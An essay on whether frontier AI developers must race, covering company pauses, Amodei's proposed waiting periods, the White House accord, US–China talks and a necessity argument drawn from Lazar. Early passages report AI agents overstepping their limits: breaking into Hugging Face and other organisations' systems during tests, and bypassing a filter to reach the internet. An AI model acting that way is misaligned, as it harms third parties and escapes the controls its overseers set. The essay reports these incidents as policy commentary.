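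Companies did hold back for shorter periods. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead by doing so.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, halted some work after a swarm of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The break-in happened in July, when the agents were supposed to be taking a test of hacking ability. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra*. Six days later, it began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

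On 20 September another of OpenAI's agents bypassed a filter meant to keep it off the internet and questioned an outside chatbot. The company then announced a broader pause in the training and use of its most capable models, and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model planned for October.

Anthropic paused its riskier training for several weeks in the summer, after its own models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Its latest delay was not prompted by an incident. The company moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, and may wait longer if it is not satisfied with its safety and security by then. Amodei said the delay had helped the company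 move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 flaws in its internal systems. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models.

People outside the company can check little of this. Tech Trenches points out that they never saw the original November date and will not see the day training starts. The blogger still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic released new versions of two models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

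These halts are still evidence against the claim that no company can stop without losing out to rivals, because companies halted work for weeks or months and stayed at or near the front. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning of the latest announcement, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy them that day. But the halts were too short to show what would happen to a company that stopped for a year, and they gave little evidence of whether rivals would stop as well.

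### The fourteen-day wait

Amodei's main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, which then help build theirs. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, The Straits Times reports. Anthropic has therefore decided to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt.

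In September, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long warned about the risks of AI, compared Dario Amodei to someone driving through thick fog at 90 kilometres an hour near the edge of the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he corrects the 50 to 85 and repeats that the driver ought to stop.

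Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that the dangerous point is six more generations of Claude away. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. In his September essay, Amodei had spoken of gaining "an extra year or two" for safety research. The 60 to 90 day wait that he wants Congress to impose would come closer, totaling 12 to 18 months over six generations.

Both totals are upper limits, because researchers could keep using older models to improve the next one during each wait. The 14-day rule therefore causes less than three months of delay. Anthropic calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen it, but at 14 days it is a very small test of whether a company can slow down alone.

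The longer wait raises the opposite problem, because a delay of 12 to 18 months exceeds the lead of 6 to 12 months that Amodei thinks American companies have over Chinese ones. If the Chinese companies did not slow down, and the waits delayed American work by close to the full amount, the Americans could lose their lead before the sixth generation. Supporters of racing are right that this is a serious risk. The risk is smaller if Chinese developers learn partly by copying American models, as Amodei fears, because slower American progress would then slow them down too.

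### Pacing together

In March 2023 an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute asked all AI developers to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, but the leading companies carried on. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He thinks today's models are much more useful for this, so a pause would no longer waste time.

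Another open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared in July 2026, and Amodei linked to it in his September essay. There he proposed three steps:

- Every leading company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as employees, so that they could verify what the company says about its safety work.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
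- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a proposal for a system of checkpoints. A model that reached a certain capability level could go no further until its developer produced evidence of particular safety properties.

The first replies were friendly. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that frontier AI development needs pacing and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, posted "Dario is right". *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the blogger Alberto, also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

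Companies have started letting in outside evaluators. Anthropic agreed to assessment by METR in October, but thezvi says the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He still thinks it is good that they let evaluators in at all.

There has been less progress on the step that would slow anyone down. When Amodei returned to the subject in November, he announced a waiting period for Anthropic alone and wanted a law to bind the others. By then, Google had released four frontier models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker.

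Competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break antitrust law. Amodei wants governments to arrange the discussions and grant limited exemptions. A company can fairly say that it may need the government's help to sign such an agreement legally, but it can still ask for that help and publish the terms on which it would slow down.

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, took a different view. He implied in September that the industry did not need to slow down together, and mentioned that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. He was arguing that companies can already hold back dangerous models when they need to, not that rivals forced Meta to race, so this is not an argument from necessity. Meta's delay gives his view some support. But his view relies on each company recognising the danger in time and accepting the loss of business, and OpenAI found out about the July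 attack only after its agents had carried it out.

Karpf objects to letting the companies decide how fast the industry should go. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning that competition. He sees this as a reason not to leave the decision to Amodei.

### Binding law and the White House accord

A law that applied to every American developer would remove the fear of losing ground to a domestic competitor. Amodei's November essay outlines such a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and some way of pacing the frontier as a whole. The speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

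He thinks federal law should set a minimum and let states go further. California already requires large developers to publish a framework for managing the most serious risks. However, thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one document for that law and kept a separate policy for its actual decisions, and he doubts anyone can write a reporting requirement that a determined company couldn't evade.

Others fear the regulator more than they fear the companies. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, who says that Amodei worries about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off. He adds that only the large companies can afford the lawyers, so they would write the rules and keep newcomers out. These are reasons to design a law carefully, and perhaps to give a new agency narrow powers, but they do not show that companies need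 to race.

The United States instead has the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

The accord could help with verification if the auditors are independent. But it doesn't limit how fast a company may develop AI, so it is not an attempt to end the race. Trump does not want such an attempt. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*, he told a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders on 19 November that people must be careful with AI's "bad elements", but that his government would not allow anything to "control or stifle" it.

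Alberto reports that Trump answered Amodei's September essay with the racing argument in its simplest form, "whoever wins AI wins". Leavy (2026) agrees with Trump in the UnHerd article *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Their worry about losing the race is reasonable, given how small Amodei thinks the American lead is. But Trump opposes even measures that would reduce that lead only slightly, so the worry does not fully explain his position.

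The absence of a law is a fact that a company has to take into account, but it is largely the president's own choice. A government that refuses to legislate cannot cite the missing law as proof that it had no alternative to racing, just as a government that wrecks negotiations cannot say that diplomacy was unavailable.

### The dialogue with China

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, in talks that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes as candid and constructive. Later that month Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House called it a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred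 name for AI, and expected the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese government called it an AI dialogue and said the next exchange would be in November.

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. He said the dialogue would move forward when Trump met Xi in Shenzhen the following week.

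The two leaders met there for an hour on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also cites the Chinese state news agency, which reported that Xi had urged the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. The article does not mention a separate session of officials under the new dialogue, so unless the leaders' conversation counts as the November exchange, there is no clear sign that the exchange took place. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

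The agreement on military decisions could prevent a terrible accident, and so might the incident channel, but neither concerns how fast companies build general AI. The dialogue's published aims are to exchange views on risks and benefits, and neither government announced a proposal to limit the race.

Some people conclude that an agreement with Beijing is hopeless. Alberto reports that Chinese officials and media dismissed Amodei's September essay as part of a "Cold War playbook", and that the state-run Global Times accused him of trying to preserve an American monopoly. Amodei also warns that an authoritarian government might sign an agreement and break it in secret. The big data centres needed to train a large model are hard to hide, but inspectors would have much more trouble seeing what researchers do with a trained model.

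The Chinese reaction is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Amodei combined his call for coordination with a demand that the United States keep its controls on exports of advanced chips to China. He also insisted that a slowdown must not let Beijing pull ahead, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Export controls may well be wise, and they make a slowdown safer for Americans, but a Chinese official could read the offer as a request to slow down and stay behind. A genuine attempt needs terms the other side could accept, and these seem designed at least partly for an American audience.

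In an earlier post, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi criticised Amodei's January essay on similar grounds. He supports export controls too, but thinks a strongly adversarial tone makes good outcomes less likely, and that Amodei ruled out most attempts at restraint by saying others would go ahead regardless. Amodei has since asked for more than he did in January. The two governments have not yet exchanged offers that would show whether either would accept a limit.

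### Three defenders and several developers

A developer that asks whether racing is necessary may consider only what it can do by itself. It cannot make OpenAI, Google or a Chinese company slow down, so it leaves a joint slowdown off its list of options. Lazar's *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* describes three defenders in a similar position. They could all survive without killing anyone if they cooperated. Lazar agrees that cooperating is not strictly an option for any one of them, because each can choose it only if the others do. But each can ask the others to cooperate, and do his part if they agree.

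Whether each defender may kill his attacker also depends on his evidence. In Lazar's variation of the case, only two of the three defenders have good reason to believe that all three will cooperate. The third may kill his attacker, but the other two may not.

The developers' situation has a similar structure. Suppose that a company estimates the risk of catastrophe like this:

| | The other company races | The other company slows down |
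|---|---|---|
| This company races | 12% | 10% |
| This company slows down | 15% | 4% |

If the other company is sure to race, this one lowers the risk from 15 to 12 per cent by racing too. If the other is sure to slow down, this one should also slow down, because that lowers the risk from 10 to 4 per cent. If this company is unsure what the other will do, it should slow down when the chance that the other will slow down is more than one in three. At 40 per cent, for example, slowing down gives an average risk of 10.6 per cent and racing 11.2 per cent.

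If both companies make the same estimate and each expects the other to race, each can say that racing is necessary. Together they impose a 12 per cent risk when they could have imposed a 4 per cent risk.

Each company thinks the world is safer if it races alone (10 per cent risk) than if its rival does (15 per cent), and they cannot both be right. If they are equally careful, so that the risk is 12.5 per cent whichever of them races alone, a company should slow down if there is more than about a 6 per cent chance that the other will. Much of the case for racing therefore rests on each company's opinion that it is the more responsible one. An outside evaluator with access to both would judge that better than either company.

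The figures are invented, but the public statements of September gave real companies new evidence. Once Altman had said that he agreed with Amodei, neither man could reasonably treat the other's refusal as certain. It would have been easy to find out more by asking exactly what OpenAI would accept and from what date. Both could fairly reply that agreeing with each other is not enough if Google and Meta carry on. They would then be like defenders who can count on each other but doubt a third.

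Lazar thinks that the three defenders may act wrongly as a group even if none of them acts wrongly alone. This applies only if they are acting together, each intending to do his part in a shared plan and believing that the others intend the same, or if they belong to an organisation that can make decisions, such as a state or an army. A random collection of people has a weaker duty to coordinate.

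Competing AI companies are not acting together in this sense, since each is trying to beat the others. So Lazar's argument does not show that they are jointly guilty of unnecessary harm. But each company still has to propose cooperation on terms the others might accept, because otherwise it has no good evidence that cooperation is unavailable. A company that helped start the race has even less excuse, if McMahan is right that people who remove their own escape routes lose some of their freedom to harm bystanders.

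The United States government could bring about a joint slowdown that no single company can, because Congress could require the same waiting period of every company under its jurisdiction. If necessity applies to what the state allows its companies to do to everyone else, the state cannot excuse the race among them on the grounds that none could stop alone. At most, it can cite competition from China.

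No body stands above the United States and China in the same way, and each could reasonably doubt that the other would keep an agreement. They are closer to Lazar's three defenders before anyone has spoken. The hostile Chinese reaction, which Trump might cite as evidence that Beijing would refuse a limit, was to an essay by the head of an American company. Beijing could well respond differently to an offer from the American president that bound both countries and included a way to check compliance.
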